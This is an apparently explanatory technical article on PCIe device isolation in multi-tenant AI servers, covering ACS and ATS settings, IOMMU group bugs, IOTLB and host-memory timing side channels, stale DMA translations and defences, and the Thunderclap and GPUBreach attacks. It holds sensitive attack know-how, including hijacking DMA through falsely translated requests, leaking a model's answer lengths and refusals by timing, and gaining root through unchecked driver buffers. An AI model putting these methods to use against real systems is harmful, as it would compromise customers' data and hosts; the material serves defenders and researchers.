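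Access Control Services (ACS), a set of functions that software turns on or off at each port, can close this shortcut. Linux treats a port as isolating only if four of these functions are on. Jason Gunthorpe lists them in a 2025 series of kernel patches, *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*. Source validation stops a device from using another device's requester ID. Request redirection sends requests for a neighbouring device up to the IOMMU, and completion redirection does the same for the replies. Upstream forwarding sends a request up even if its target lies below the bridge handling it.

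Redirection changes only the route a request takes, so the request still reaches the neighbour if the sender's IOMMU table maps the neighbour's BAR. For the host's own devices in passthrough mode, redirection makes the route longer, but the IOMMU does not check the request.

### Two GPUs and one RNIC

Suppose one switch connects the first customer's GPU A with the second customer's GPU B and RNIC. Each customer works in a virtual machine, so the IOMMU translates addresses for all three devices. Their requests for main memory always go up to the IOMMU, but the switch's ports determine whether requests on the six one-way routes between the devices do too.

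| Route | Redirection off at all three ports | On only at GPU A's port | On at all three ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A to GPU B or the RNIC | Open | The IOMMU refuses | The IOMMU refuses |
| GPU B or the RNIC to GPU A | Open | Open | The IOMMU refuses |
| Between GPU B and the RNIC | Open | Open | Through the IOMMU, if the second customer's table maps the target |
| Correct isolation groups | One group of three devices | One group of three devices | Three groups of one device |

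The middle column is the easiest to get wrong. An ACS setting on a port controls only what the device behind that port may send, not what other devices send to it. The first customer can't attack the second, but the second can still read GPU A's memory.

Linux puts two devices in the same IOMMU group if one can send requests to the other without a check. VFIO, the part of the kernel that assigns devices to virtual machines, does not let two owners share a group. Red Hat adds that every level between a device and the IOMMU needs ACS. If one level lacks it, all the devices below that level have to stay in the same group.

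Gunthorpe found that Linux formed these groups incorrectly. The kernel gave every device its own group even when redirection was off at a switch's downstream ports, so VFIO would have let a provider split the devices between customers. He called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model". He thinks it went unnoticed for so long because people rarely use the kernel options that turn ACS off for particular devices. His patches put everything below a switch that doesn't isolate its devices into one group. He warns that this will enlarge groups on existing machines, and that some owners will have to turn ACS on before they can assign devices separately again. Operators should check whether their kernel includes the change.

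An IOMMU group that is too small produces no error, whereas one that is too large causes a visible failure. In April 2026, for example, a user reported in the mailing-list thread *Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms* that a virtual machine would not start after a kernel update had rearranged the groups.

The list of groups can also go out of date. Gunthorpe (2026) explained that Linux sets ACS at boot if an IOMMU driver is present and does not change it afterwards. If an administrator's script later turns redirection off, the groups will probably look the same as before. Van de Meer (2026), in *BIOS erklärt, Teil 11*, counted 102 groups on his own server, most with a single device. Administrators want single-device groups, but the list is worth comparing with the ports' current settings, which `lspci -vvv` prints. He also warns against the "ACS override", a workaround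 that makes the kernel treat devices as separated when the hardware doesn't separate them.

Port settings can be unreliable. On one small switch, the Pericom PI7C9X2G608, request redirection does not work, according to the manufacturer's list of faults. Helgaas (2026) accepted a Linux workaround in *Add ACS quirk for Pericom PI7C9X2G608 switches*. A switch with corrupt firmware could report that redirection is on but ignore the setting. In an exchange that Shrivastava (2026) quotes, Gunthorpe acknowledged that devices can ignore ACS settings, but he didn't think this part of Linux should try to defend against hostile devices.

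### What redirection costs

Redirection removes the switch-only route that makes GPUDirect RDMA fast. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, part of its GPU communication library guide, warns of "a significant performance reduction or even a hang". NVIDIA therefore advises turning ACS off in PCIe switches on bare-metal servers, which run no virtual machines. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives the same advice.

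Neither company says how much redirection reduces throughput, but the layout of a server allows an estimate. In the HGX H200 system that NVIDIA's *Appendix* on virtual machine settings describes, each of the eight GPUs shares a switch with one RNIC. Suppose the RNIC carries 400 gigabits a second in each direction at once. On the direct route, neither stream uses the switch's upstream link. With redirection, both go up that link and back down. A 16-lane fifth-generation PCIe link carries about 500 gigabits a second each way, and the two streams need 800. Each would fall to about 250, a loss of more than a third, before counting any delay in the processor. If traffic flowed in only one direction, the link could carry it, and the main drawback would be the longer route.

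On a single-user machine, the owner wants the RNIC to reach the GPUs anyway, so turning ACS off removes little protection except a check on faulty or corrupt devices. NVIDIA notes that virtual machines need ACS, and both companies recommend keeping it on for them and adding ATS.

### How ATS restores the direct route

Address Translation Services (ATS) let a device keep its own copies of the IOMMU's translations. An RNIC that belongs to a virtual machine would use ATS as follows to write to a GPU:

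1. The RNIC sends the IOMMU a translation request with the I/O virtual address of a page in the GPU's memory window.
2. The IOMMU walks the RNIC's page tables and returns the physical address and the permissions.
3. The RNIC stores the answer in its own cache.
4. The RNIC sends its writes with the physical address and sets a field in each packet that marks the address as translated.
5. The switch sends these marked writes straight to the GPU, if the port allows it.
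6. When the operating system removes the mapping, the IOMMU sends the RNIC an invalidation. The RNIC has to delete its copy and confirm that it has done so.

The detour now happens once per page instead of once per packet. With 2 MB pages, our 128 MiB batch needs 64 translation requests, after which all 524,288 writes can take the direct route.

NVIDIA's settings for virtual machines keep the four isolating functions on and add an exception for translated requests. NVIDIA's RNICs come with ATS turned off, so the administrator has to enable it on each card and reboot the host. The port settings are lost at every reboot, so a script has to reapply them.

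| ACS function | Bare metal, NVIDIA's advice | Needed for isolation in Linux | Virtual machines with ATS, NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Off | Yes | On |
| Request redirection | Off | Yes | On |
| Completion redirection | Off | Yes | On |
| Upstream forwarding | Off | Yes | On |
| Direct route for translated requests | Off | No | On |
| Blocking of translated requests | Off | No | Off |
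| Egress control (a list of neighbours that a device may reach directly) | Off | No | Off |

NVIDIA's quick test for ACS checks only for source validation, which does not redirect traffic. An operator who wants isolation should check all four functions on every switch port.

### The trust that ATS requires

The weak point is the fourth step, because the device itself fills in the physical address and the mark. The IOMMU normally does not retranslate a request for main memory that is marked as translated. According to *Add opt-in for ATS support on discrete devices*, a 2023 kernel patch, the IOMMU checks only that the device may send such requests and does not validate the address. An RNIC with corrupt firmware could therefore hijack DMA by marking any physical address as translated, and reach the memory of the host or any customer even if every page table is correct. Requests that take the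 direct route to a GPU don't pass through the IOMMU at all.

The IOMMU can limit this trust, because its entry for each device records whether the device may use ATS. Linux refuses ATS to devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt. *Disable ATS support on untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) describes a flaw in the first version of that rule. The kernel no longer turned on ATS for these devices, but the IOMMU still accepted translated requests from any device that advertised the feature. Lu's change made the IOMMU block such requests from devices on external ports.

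The switch can provide a second barrier. *Enforce pci=noats with Transaction Blocking* (Williamson, 2021) describes how Linux uses ACS to block translated requests from untrusted devices. The direct route between RNIC and GPU needs this blocking turned off. In 2023, Intel's IOMMU code was stricter and allowed ATS only for certain devices built into the processor package and listed by the firmware. A patch that year proposed an option to relax the rule, particularly for cloud providers' own devices. Arm's design also has a split mode, in which the device caches only the first of two translations and the IOMMU still performs the second.

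For a separate RNIC on the direct route, protection depends on the card's firmware. That may be acceptable if the provider owns the card, verifies its firmware and prevents customers from replacing it, but it is a poor arrangement if a customer can load firmware.

Owners cannot turn off ATS on every device. Chen (2026), in *Allow ATS to be always on for pre-CXL devices*, reports that certain NVIDIA GPUs and network cards need ATS even when the IOMMU is otherwise bypassed. The patch makes Linux keep ATS on for them. Reviewing a related patch, *Allow ATS to be always on for CXL.cache capable devices*, Gunthorpe (2026) wrote that the kernel must still turn ATS off for a device it has blocked from memory.

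The device's cache also weakens strict invalidation. The kernel can wait for the device to confirm that it has deleted an old translation, but a faulty device may never respond. Chen (2026) found in *Quarantine device upon ATC invalidation timeout* that Linux's driver for Arm IOMMUs ignored the resulting error. The device could then keep using a page that the operating system had already reassigned, silently corrupting the data there. Chen proposed that the kernel identify the device, block its translated requests and quarantine it until it is successfully reset. PCIe also permits a device to ignore invalidations during a reset, so Chen proposed in *Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets* that the kernel turn ATS off until the reset is over.

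A provider can reduce the risk by renting all the devices behind a switch to one customer. On the HGX H200, a customer who rents a GPU together with its RNIC doesn't share the switch with another customer's GPU. However, a compromised RNIC can still send falsely marked requests up to main memory. Egress control could in principle separate devices more precisely. In the example above, it might let GPU B and the RNIC exchange data directly while isolating GPU A, but Gunthorpe notes that Linux has no way to enable it.

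### What the devices still share

Even after the provider has separated the addresses, the devices still compete for the same translation caches and main memory, so one customer's transfers can slow another's. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) measured this on a small Arm development board, where competition inside the IOMMU made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. Large transfers slowed less because translating an address takes little time compared with moving the data. The board's nearest translation cache held only 64 entries, so the figure does not apply to a large server.

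An attacker can also use such delays as a side channel, measuring them to learn what a neighbour is doing. The attacker times transfers to its own memory and never reads or changes the victim's memory, so the attacks below leak information but do not hijack transfers.

Kim, Park and colleagues timed the IOTLB of an Intel Xeon Silver 4316 in *DEVIOUS* (2023). For 4 KB pages, this cache has 32 sets of eight entries, and part of the I/O virtual address determines which set a translation goes into. The attacker's device accesses eight of its own pages to fill one set, waits, and then accesses them again. If the victim's device has used a page from the same set in the meantime, its translation has replaced one of the attacker's, and the second round takes longer.

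With a GPU, the difference was about 1,600 out of 176,000 processor cycles. An RNIC can do the same from another computer by sending RDMA reads to memory it is allowed to access, but network noise hides much of the signal. Kim and colleagues solved this by accessing the pages in an order that turns one lost translation into eight, which raised the difference from 1,145 cycles to 6,323.

| Attacker's device | What the attacker inferred | Result |
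|---|---|---|
| GPU in a virtual machine | Bits sent on purpose by a second virtual machine with its own GPU | 2.54 kilobits a second with 2.18% errors; 40.64 kilobits a second with 16 sets |
| GPU in a virtual machine | When someone pressed a key in a remote login session to another virtual machine | Within 0.81 milliseconds of the packet's arrival, on average |
| RNIC on another computer | Whether another client had read a particular item in a database | 89.47% accuracy from one observation, 99.18% from 20 |
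| RNIC on another computer | Which website a user had opened, from the browser's use of the GPU | 98.90% accuracy among 100 sites, 86.75% among 300 |

The keystroke attack recovers only when keys are pressed, though the timing helps an attacker guess which keys they were. The website test favored the attacker because the victim visited only sites on a known list. An attacker would need new training data for a different GPU model or browser version. All four attacks need the attacker's and the victim's devices to share an IOTLB, so a provider can prevent them by placing customers behind different IOMMUs. Kim and colleagues also suggest dividing the IOTLB between customers, which requires new hardware, and detecting attacks with the processor's IOTLB counters, which slowed their machine by less than 5%.

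### Reading a language model's activity through host memory

Separate IOMMUs are not always enough to isolate GPUs that share a server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and victim used different GPUs with no NVLink between them. The GPUs were behind separate IOMMUs with separate IOTLBs, but both IOMMUs kept their page tables in the same main memory, behind the same memory controller. The attacker ran an ordinary GPU program that repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and timed the reads.

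The reads slowed more when the victim wrote to more distinct pages. With the victim writing at a constant 4 gigabytes a second, reusing a small region had almost no effect, while writing across a large region added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. Song and colleagues attribute the delay to page-table walks, which occur when the victim's pages no longer fit in its IOTLB. The effect disappeared when they turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned the IOMMU back on. This is good evidence that the IOMMU is involved, though they did not observe the walks directly and could repeat the test on only one of their three machines. Leaving the IOMMU off would stop this leak but make hijacks possible.

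Two cooperating customers could use the channel to send 20 bits a second with almost no errors, which is slow but enough for an encryption key. The attacks on an unwitting victim targeted language models that kept part of their data in host memory. A longer answer keeps the memory busy for longer, so the attacker could estimate the answer's length. In the main test, where the researchers set the lengths, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means a perfect ordering. When the model's output determined the length instead, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

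These figures count only the runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began. On the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine attempts, but not when requests came a second or less apart. Busy services usually receive requests more often than that.

Song and colleagues also inferred whether a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, and guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.955, from a test of 44 prompts on a very small model. Two attempts on a model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.65 and 0.82, and a third failed. The attack did no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B, and it could not work on Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the forbidden prompts at full length.

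The channel works only if the victim writes to host memory steadily, averaging more than about 2 gigabytes a second. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, writes in short bursts when it moves its cache to host memory. In four configurations, the attacker could not even tell whether vLLM was active. Customers are most at risk if they run models too large for their GPU and stream the rest from host memory.

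Song and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, the victim constantly accessed 256 MiB of host memory, regardless of its workload. This stopped the attacker from distinguishing the victim's workloads, but it continuously uses memory bandwidth. Placing the customers on different memory controllers worked better. A victim added 336 nanoseconds to each read when it shared the attacker's controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds when it used the other one. A two-socket server with one such memory domain per socket can separate only two customers this way, even if it has eight GPUs to rent out.

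## Closing the gaps inside permitted memory

Even when the IOMMU translates every request, a device can reach memory that nobody meant to share with it. The IOMMU grants access in whole pages, so if a buffer fills only part of a page, the device can also reach other data on that page. Linux also normally leaves the access in place for a short time after the driver unmaps the buffer. A malicious device can exploit both weaknesses without causing a fault, because its requests match translations that the IOMMU still accepts.

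### The rest of the page

An IOMMU entry usually covers at least 4,096 bytes. A driver that maps a 1,500-byte packet buffer therefore also exposes the other 2,596 bytes of the page to the network card. If the buffer crosses a page boundary, the kernel has to map both pages, and the exposed surplus is 6,692 bytes.

Those extra bytes could hold almost anything, because the kernel packs several small allocations into one page to save memory. *DMAAUTH* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) logged 5.2 million mappings on an emulated computer with ordinary disks, USB devices and a network card. The buffers ranged from 1 byte to 512 KiB, and only 30.2% filled a whole number of pages.

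Linux's network code adds another danger because it stores a record directly behind the packet data, with pointers that the kernel later follows, including one that can lead to a function. When Wang and colleagues had a malicious card overwrite the whole page, the host crashed every time, even with the IOMMU on. More selective changes let the card choose which kernel code would run. *Thunderclap*, by Markettos and colleagues, had already demonstrated an attack using the same weakness.

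Large buffers expose little extra memory for their size. Our 128 MiB batch fills a whole number of pages, so it exposes no other memory if it starts on a page boundary. If it starts anywhere else, its first and last pages together expose 4,096 extra bytes. Large pages don't change this, because the kernel uses a 2 MB entry only where the buffer fills the whole 2 MB.

### The last ten milliseconds

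With delayed invalidation, the IOTLB can keep a buffer's translation after the driver has released the buffer. The Linux kernel source code from April 2026 limits how long this stale translation can last. Each processor core keeps a queue of released mappings for each set of page tables, which normally belongs to one device. The kernel clears that device's translations when a queue reaches about 256 entries or a 10-millisecond timer runs out. Niklas Schnelle introduced an exception that allows 32,768 entries and a full second, but it applies only to certain virtual machines on IBM's s390 mainframes, so it doesn't affect an ordinary AI server.

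A device that moves 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of a 400-gigabit RNIC, could transfer this much in one such window:

50 GB/s × 0.01 s = 500 MB

That is nearly four times the size of our batch. But the device can reach 500 MB of different memory only if the IOTLB still holds translations for all of it. The IOTLB that Kim and colleagues measured holds 256 translations, which cover 1 MiB with 4 KB pages. A device could read that 1 MiB more than 470 times in 10 milliseconds and see whatever the system writes there next. With 2 MB pages, the IOTLB might still hold translations for the whole batch, so large pages can leave more memory exposed after it is released.

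A busy network card usually has less time. If one core releases a million buffers a second, that core's queue fills in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Within the window, a device can change data that the system has already checked, such as a packet that has passed the firewall. It can also read or overwrite whatever the kernel puts in the page next. This can take very little time. In *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks*, Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016) describe a bug in their own code that overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of its release and crashed Linux.

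A software bug can also leave the page-table entry itself in place after the kernel has freed the page. The device can then access the page indefinitely, even if the IOTLB is cleared. *DMGuard* presents a defence, tested on Android devices, that tracks the state of each physical page so that no processor, GPU or IOMMU table still points to a page the kernel has freed.

### Reading a disk's data through a network card

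*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2024) showed that one device could steal another's data through a stale translation. The researchers ran Linux 6.4 on an emulated computer with two processor cores, 1 GB of memory and an Intel IOMMU set to delayed invalidation. The attacker was a modified emulated network card, and the victim was a disk. Each device had its own, correct page tables. The researchers filled the disk with a marker value and ran network and disk benchmarks at the same time.

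The card kept a list of addresses that its driver had given it for outgoing packets. After each permitted read, it tried to read an address from the list again, and it removed any address where the read failed. In some cases the driver had already released the buffer and the kernel had given its physical page to the disk. The IOTLB still held the card's old translation, so the card could read what the disk had just written.

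The marker appeared consistently in the card's stolen reads. Some of these leaks instead occurred because the two devices' buffers shared a page. When the researchers blocked stale translations, a small leak remained until they also made the kernel copy data through separate buffers.

The attack needs a malicious device inside the machine, delayed invalidation and steady traffic on both devices. The emulated machine ran a genuine kernel, so the quick reuse of pages is real kernel behaviour, although the machine's 1 GB of memory may have made reuse more frequent than on a server. It is less clear how well the attack would work on real hardware, because the emulated IOTLB had 1,024 entries and a real one may have as few as 32. With so few entries, other traffic could push out the old translation before the malicious card used it, though the card could counter this by using the translation regularly.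 Rajapaksha and colleagues left a test with a programmable card for later work.

### The cost of strict invalidation

Strict invalidation stops this theft, but it does not protect other data on a page that is still mapped.

The overhead of strict invalidation depends on how often drivers release buffers. Rajapaksha and colleagues found that one invalidation took an average of 2,548 processor cycles (about 1.1 microseconds) on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 and 6,968 cycles (about 2.5 microseconds) on an AMD EPYC 7402P. They also ran 16 parallel streams between two Intel servers connected at 200 gigabits a second. Throughput was 197.9 gigabits a second without the IOMMU, 197.7 with delayed invalidation and 140.4 with strict invalidation, a loss of 29%.

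Processor cores can also delay each other, because they share one locked queue for IOMMU commands. In Markuze and colleagues' tests on a 40-gigabit network, an invalidation took 0.61 microseconds when one core was receiving packets. With 16 cores, each packet waited about 70 microseconds for the lock, and throughput was a fifth of what it was with delayed invalidation.

Address translation can reduce throughput even without strict invalidation. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (KTH, 2023) reports that IOTLB misses reduced throughput by up to 20% at 200 gigabits a second, and that larger pages recovered the loss. Rajapaksha and colleagues saw almost no loss with delayed invalidation. The processors and traffic may explain the difference, so operators should measure throughput on their own servers. Processor load can be misleading, because throughput in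 the KTH study stopped rising while the receiving processor still had plenty of spare capacity.

*Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that strict invalidation doesn't have to be slow. Strict invalidation makes IOTLB misses unavoidable, so the researchers reduced the time each miss takes. Their code, xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, gives each ring of network buffers a contiguous range of I/O virtual addresses, which lets the IOMMU reuse its cached copies of the upper table levels. The kernel clears those copies only when the structure of the tables changes, and it releases all the pages of one transfer together. They report that this removes nearly all the overhead without new hardware. However, the code is a patch for Linux 6.0.3, so an operator would have to adapt it to a current kernel and maintain it.

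Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a hardware change instead. Each IOTLB entry would get one extra bit, which the IOMMU would clear as soon as the driver released the buffer. A request that hit an entry with a cleared bit would fail, so the slower invalidation could happen later. They built this only in an emulator, where it was 12.7% faster than strict invalidation but 16% slower than delayed invalidation.

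### Copying and whole-page allocation

Copying data through dedicated buffers protects the rest of the page and released memory. Markuze and colleagues gave each device a pool of permanently mapped buffers on pages that hold nothing else. The kernel copies outgoing data into the pool before a transfer and incoming data out of it afterwards. The device can never access the original memory, so there is no mapping to invalidate. A late write by the device changes only the copy in the pool.

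For a 1,500-byte packet, copying took 0.11 microseconds, less than a fifth of the time for an invalidation. At 64 KB, copying took 4.65 microseconds, slightly more than the 4.58 for mapping and strict invalidation, and it also pushed useful data out of the processor's cache. With 16 cores on the 40-gigabit network, copying matched the throughput of an unprotected machine but used up to 60% more processor time. The pools took up less than 256 MB, but they keep old data, which an attacker who later takes over the device could read.

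Linux has its own version of this defence, but uses it for security only on devices marked as untrusted. These are generally devices on external ports, so a GPU or RNIC in an internal slot normally doesn't get this protection. In Rajapaksha and colleagues' hardware test, strict invalidation alone gave 71% of the throughput of delayed invalidation, and adding Linux's copying reduced that to 67%.

Another option is to give every DMA buffer its own pages. Linux already does this for memory that a driver and a device share for long periods, such as command rings. This needs no copying, but it wastes a lot of memory when the buffers are small. For example, 100,000 packet buffers of 1,500 bytes would take 410 MB instead of 150 MB.

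Using whole pages everywhere is also hard. Markuze and colleagues point out that many parts of the kernel allocate buffers that may later be used in a transfer, and developers would have to find them all. Whole pages also don't help when the kernel stores its own record in the same allocation as the data, as Linux's network code does. And without strict invalidation, the device can still use a stale translation after the driver releases the page.

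### Checking the exact limits of a buffer

Wang and colleagues' DMAAUTH adds a hardware unit called the Authenticator between the devices and memory. When a driver maps a buffer, the kernel creates an entry that records the buffer's first and last byte, whether the device may read or write, and a random number. The kernel then computes a short signature from this entry, the upper part of the buffer's address and a secret key. The signature determines where the kernel stores the entry in a table inside the Authenticator. The kernel also puts the signature in the unused top bits of the address and gives the resulting address to the device.

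The Authenticator handles each request in four steps:

1. It uses the signature to find the table entry.
2. It computes the signature again and compares the two.
3. It checks the permission and whether the request stays within the buffer.
4. It removes the signature and passes the address on, to the IOMMU if there is one.

The signature doesn't cover the lowest bits of the address, because devices often add an offset to the address they receive, as they did in 75.2% of the accesses that Wang and colleagues logged. When the driver releases the buffer, the kernel clears the permissions and changes the random number, so the old address stops working immediately.

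The design stopped all six attacks in the researchers' tests, including attacks on the rest of the page and on released memory. On a programmable chip, it reduced throughput by an average of 1.0% and added 1.8% to processor time. For a simple IOMMU with delayed invalidation on the same chip, the figures were 5.6% and 5.8%.

These percentages may not hold for an AI server. Wang and colleagues deliberately limited the test system's memory path to about 800 megabytes a second, roughly a sixtieth of the 50 gigabytes a second in the example above. One mapping can cover at most 4 GiB, so an 80 GiB buffer would need 20 mappings. The largest table they suggest for a server would need 64 MiB of memory on the processor chip. They assumed that GPUs and their firmware are trustworthy, and tested only a malicious network card. The Authenticator might work against a compromised GPU on PCIe, but nobody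 has shown this.

*DMAArmor*, a 2026 conference poster by Li, Li and colleagues, places the check on the PCIe link. A programmable chip sits directly in front of an untrusted device and inspects every packet in both directions. A kernel module gives the chip the exact limits of each buffer as drivers map and release memory. The chip returns zeros for out-of-bounds reads and discards out-of-bounds writes. A single update to the chip's table ends access to a buffer.

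The chip also blocks all DMA until the operating system has loaded the first table, which would protect the server while it boots. The drivers and processor need no changes, but every untrusted device needs its own chip. Protecting the eight GPUs and eight cluster RNICs in a DGX B300 would take 16 chips, each fast enough for its PCIe link. Li and colleagues have not yet published overhead figures, and they list speed tests and compatibility with a wide range of devices as future work.

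| Remedy | Protects the rest of the page? | Protects released memory? | Cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict invalidation | No | Yes | 29% of throughput at 200 gigabits a second | In Linux |
| Fast & Safe | No | Yes | Almost none, according to Rubin and colleagues | Research patch for Linux 6.0.3 |
| Copying through dedicated buffers | Yes | Yes | Up to 60% more processor time at 40 gigabits a second | In Linux for untrusted devices; Markuze and colleagues' version is a prototype |
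| Whole-page allocation | Yes, unless the kernel keeps its own data in the buffer's pages | No | 2.7 times the memory for 1,500-byte buffers | In Linux for long-lived shared memory |
| DMAAUTH | Yes | Yes | 1.0% of throughput and 1.8% more processor time, on a slow test system | Prototypes on a programmable chip and in emulators |
| DMAArmor | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Not yet measured | Research design |

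### Accelerators and network cards

For an accelerator's large buffers, whole pages and strict invalidation are the better choice. Our 128 MiB batch takes 1.3 milliseconds to cross an 800-gigabit network. One invalidation on the Intel server would add less than 0.1% to that time, and 64 invalidations, one for each 2 MB page, would add about 5%. Copying the batch at the speed Markuze and colleagues measured for 64 KB buffers would take one core 9.5 milliseconds, about seven times as long as the transfer. Markuze and colleagues also recommend strict invalidation for huge GPU buffers and suggest copying only the partial pages at either end, though their prototype doesn't include this.

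The overhead is often lower still, because AI programs tend to keep their buffers mapped for the whole job. A compromised device then has legitimate access to those buffers for hours, and none of these remedies prevents that. The buffers should therefore hold only data the device needs. Strict invalidation matters most at the end of the job, when the memory may go to another customer.

A network card that handles ordinary packets constantly maps and releases small buffers, so copying suits it better. At 0.11 microseconds per 1,500-byte packet, copying a 400-gigabit stream would occupy nearly four cores. That may be too much for a server that needs its processors for other work, but a management port with little traffic would use little processor time. If copying isn't available for the card, strict invalidation at least protects released memory, and the delay it adds will hardly affect a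 slow port.

An RNIC can carry both RDMA traffic and ordinary packets, but Linux applies one invalidation setting to its whole IOMMU group. Strict invalidation would then slow the ordinary packets, even though the RDMA traffic needs very few invalidations. The DGX B300 makes the choice easier because it has separate cards for the cluster network and for storage and management. An operator can use strict invalidation for the GPUs and cluster RNICs with little slowdown, then measure its effect on the other cards before choosing their setting.

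## Making the driver distrust its own accelerator

An IOMMU can confine a GPU to exactly the buffers its driver has mapped, but a hostile GPU may still take over the host through those buffers. A device and its driver have to share some memory. The driver writes commands there, and the device writes back which commands it has finished, how long a message is, or which address caused an error. If the driver uses these values without checking them, the device can influence code that runs with the kernel's privileges.

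Suppose a driver has a private 4,096-byte buffer for messages, and the device writes in shared memory that its next message is 5,000 bytes long. If the driver does not check that length against the size of its buffer, it copies all 5,000 bytes, and the last 904 overwrite whatever kernel data follows the buffer. The IOMMU does not block the overwrite, because the device sent only permitted DMA requests and the IOMMU does not check writes made by the processor, such as this copy.

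Markettos and colleagues compare this shared memory to system calls, which ordinary programs use to request services from the kernel. Kernel developers have spent decades hardening system calls against malicious programs. Device drivers contain millions of lines of code, but their developers mostly assumed that the device would behave correctly.

### Thunderclap

Before *Thunderclap*, researchers' attack cards sent raw read and write requests, which a working IOMMU blocked. Some researchers suspected that an attacker could bypass the IOMMU through memory that the system deliberately shares with devices, but they had published no such attack.

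Markettos and colleagues built a card that also worked as a network card. They took the software model of an Intel network card from QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, and ran it on a processor inside a programmable chip. The chip turned the model's simulated memory accesses into real PCIe requests. The operating system found what looked like an ordinary network card, loaded the driver and mapped buffers for it. Extra code on the chip then misused those buffers. The researchers tried the card on nine computers, from laptops to a server.

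FreeBSD illustrates the problem best, because it gave each device its own IOMMU table. A card that sent only raw requests could not reach any memory. But a card that functioned as a network card received packet buffers, as any network card must. FreeBSD keeps a record next to the packet data, and this record can include the address of a function for the kernel to call when it frees the buffer. The card replaced that address, and the kernel then ran code of the attacker's choice.

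macOS had the same kind of record and also used one IOMMU table for all devices. The card could therefore read the buffers of the computer's own network port, including the decrypted contents of a VPN connection.

Linux kept its function addresses on a different page, which blocked this version of the attack, although the record that Linux stores after the packet data could allow a similar one. The card could still read other kernel data on the same pages as its buffers. It kept a page mapped by never reporting a packet as sent, then read what the kernel later stored on the rest of that page. Linux also turned on ATS for any device that advertised it, and with ATS the card could access all of memory.

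| System | IOMMU in the survey | What the card could do | Vendor's response by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | Read and change all memory | Protection against Thunderbolt devices, on machines sold with Windows 10 version 1803 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Used only for an optional security feature | Read and change almost all memory outside that feature's protected area | The same |
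| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default, with one table for all devices | Read VPN traffic; open a root shell | Disguised function addresses from version 10.12.4 |
| Linux (Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat) | Off by default, with a table for each device | Read VPN traffic and kernel data; reach all memory through ATS | IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports and ATS off, in kernel 4.21 (released as 5.0) |
| FreeBSD | Off by default, with a table for each device | Choose which kernel code runs | None; the project did not count malicious devices as a threat |

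Markettos and colleagues turned the IOMMU on before attacking Linux and FreeBSD. Apple's fix combines each function address with a secret number that the card can't read, and Apple also moved some settings out of the card's reach. A malicious card could still crash the kernel after these changes. The researchers preferred Linux's approach of keeping function addresses on a page the device can't access, but Apple seems to have considered that too large a change to its network code.

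The Windows and Linux fixes cover external ports, so they do little against a GPU in an internal slot.

### GPUBreach

Thunderclap required someone to plug in a special card. *GPUBreach* starts from an ordinary CUDA program that uses Rowhammer to corrupt its own GPU page tables, as GDDRHammer and GeForge do.

Lin and colleagues searched six memory banks, the blocks into which a memory chip is divided, on an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. In about 21 hours they found 34 bits that flipped, nine of them usable. Once a usable bit was known, the program gained control of all GPU memory in less than 20 seconds.

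The attacker could then target other programs on the same GPU. One victim used NVIDIA's cryptographic library to exchange keys, and each private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The attacker recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges. An altered branch ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models but changed their running time by less than 7%, so the victim would have little reason to suspect tampering.

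To reach the host, the program points its page tables at host memory. If the IOMMU translates addresses, the GPU can reach only what NVIDIA's driver has mapped for it. These mappings include a queue of messages from the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's firmware, and a buffer in which the GPU's memory management unit reports faults. Normally, only these trusted parts of the GPU write there. The IOMMU can't distinguish their writes from the attacker's, because both carry the GPU's requester ID.

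Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from such buffers as copy lengths, loop limits or array positions without checking them. The source code had checks for some values, but these were included only in debugging builds, not in the released driver.

In the attack that gained root access, the program changed the stated size of a message before the driver read it. The driver then copied too much data into a fixed-size buffer and overwrote the pointers next to it. This let the attacker write to kernel memory and give the program root access. The kernel remained stable, but the GPU needed a reset.

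The Hacker News quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, attributing this last step to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". NVIDIA can fix those bugs with a software update, though it can't repair the memory chips that way. Checking the GPU's identity and firmware would not have stopped the attack, since both were genuine.

The test machine was a workstation with an AMD Ryzen processor, Ubuntu 22.04 and NVIDIA driver 580.95.05. The part of the attack that targets the host worked on driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked with a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but the researchers simulated the bit flips on those two cards because none occurred.

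GPUBreach has three main preconditions besides vulnerable memory:

- **Error correction is off.** The correction code would repair the single flipped bits that the attack relies on.
- **Unified memory is on.** This CUDA feature moves pages between the host and the GPU automatically. It also lets a program create the small pages it needs to get page tables placed next to its own data. With small pages, this takes about 1 GB of memory. With ordinary 2 MB pages it would take about 256 GB, more than the card has.
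- **The attacker knows where the kernel is in memory.** Linux chooses a random location at each start. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has already learned it through a separate timing leak.

They also list the settings in which the attack works.

| Setting | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Works | Does not work |
| Unified memory | Does not work | Works |
| IOMMU | Works | Works |
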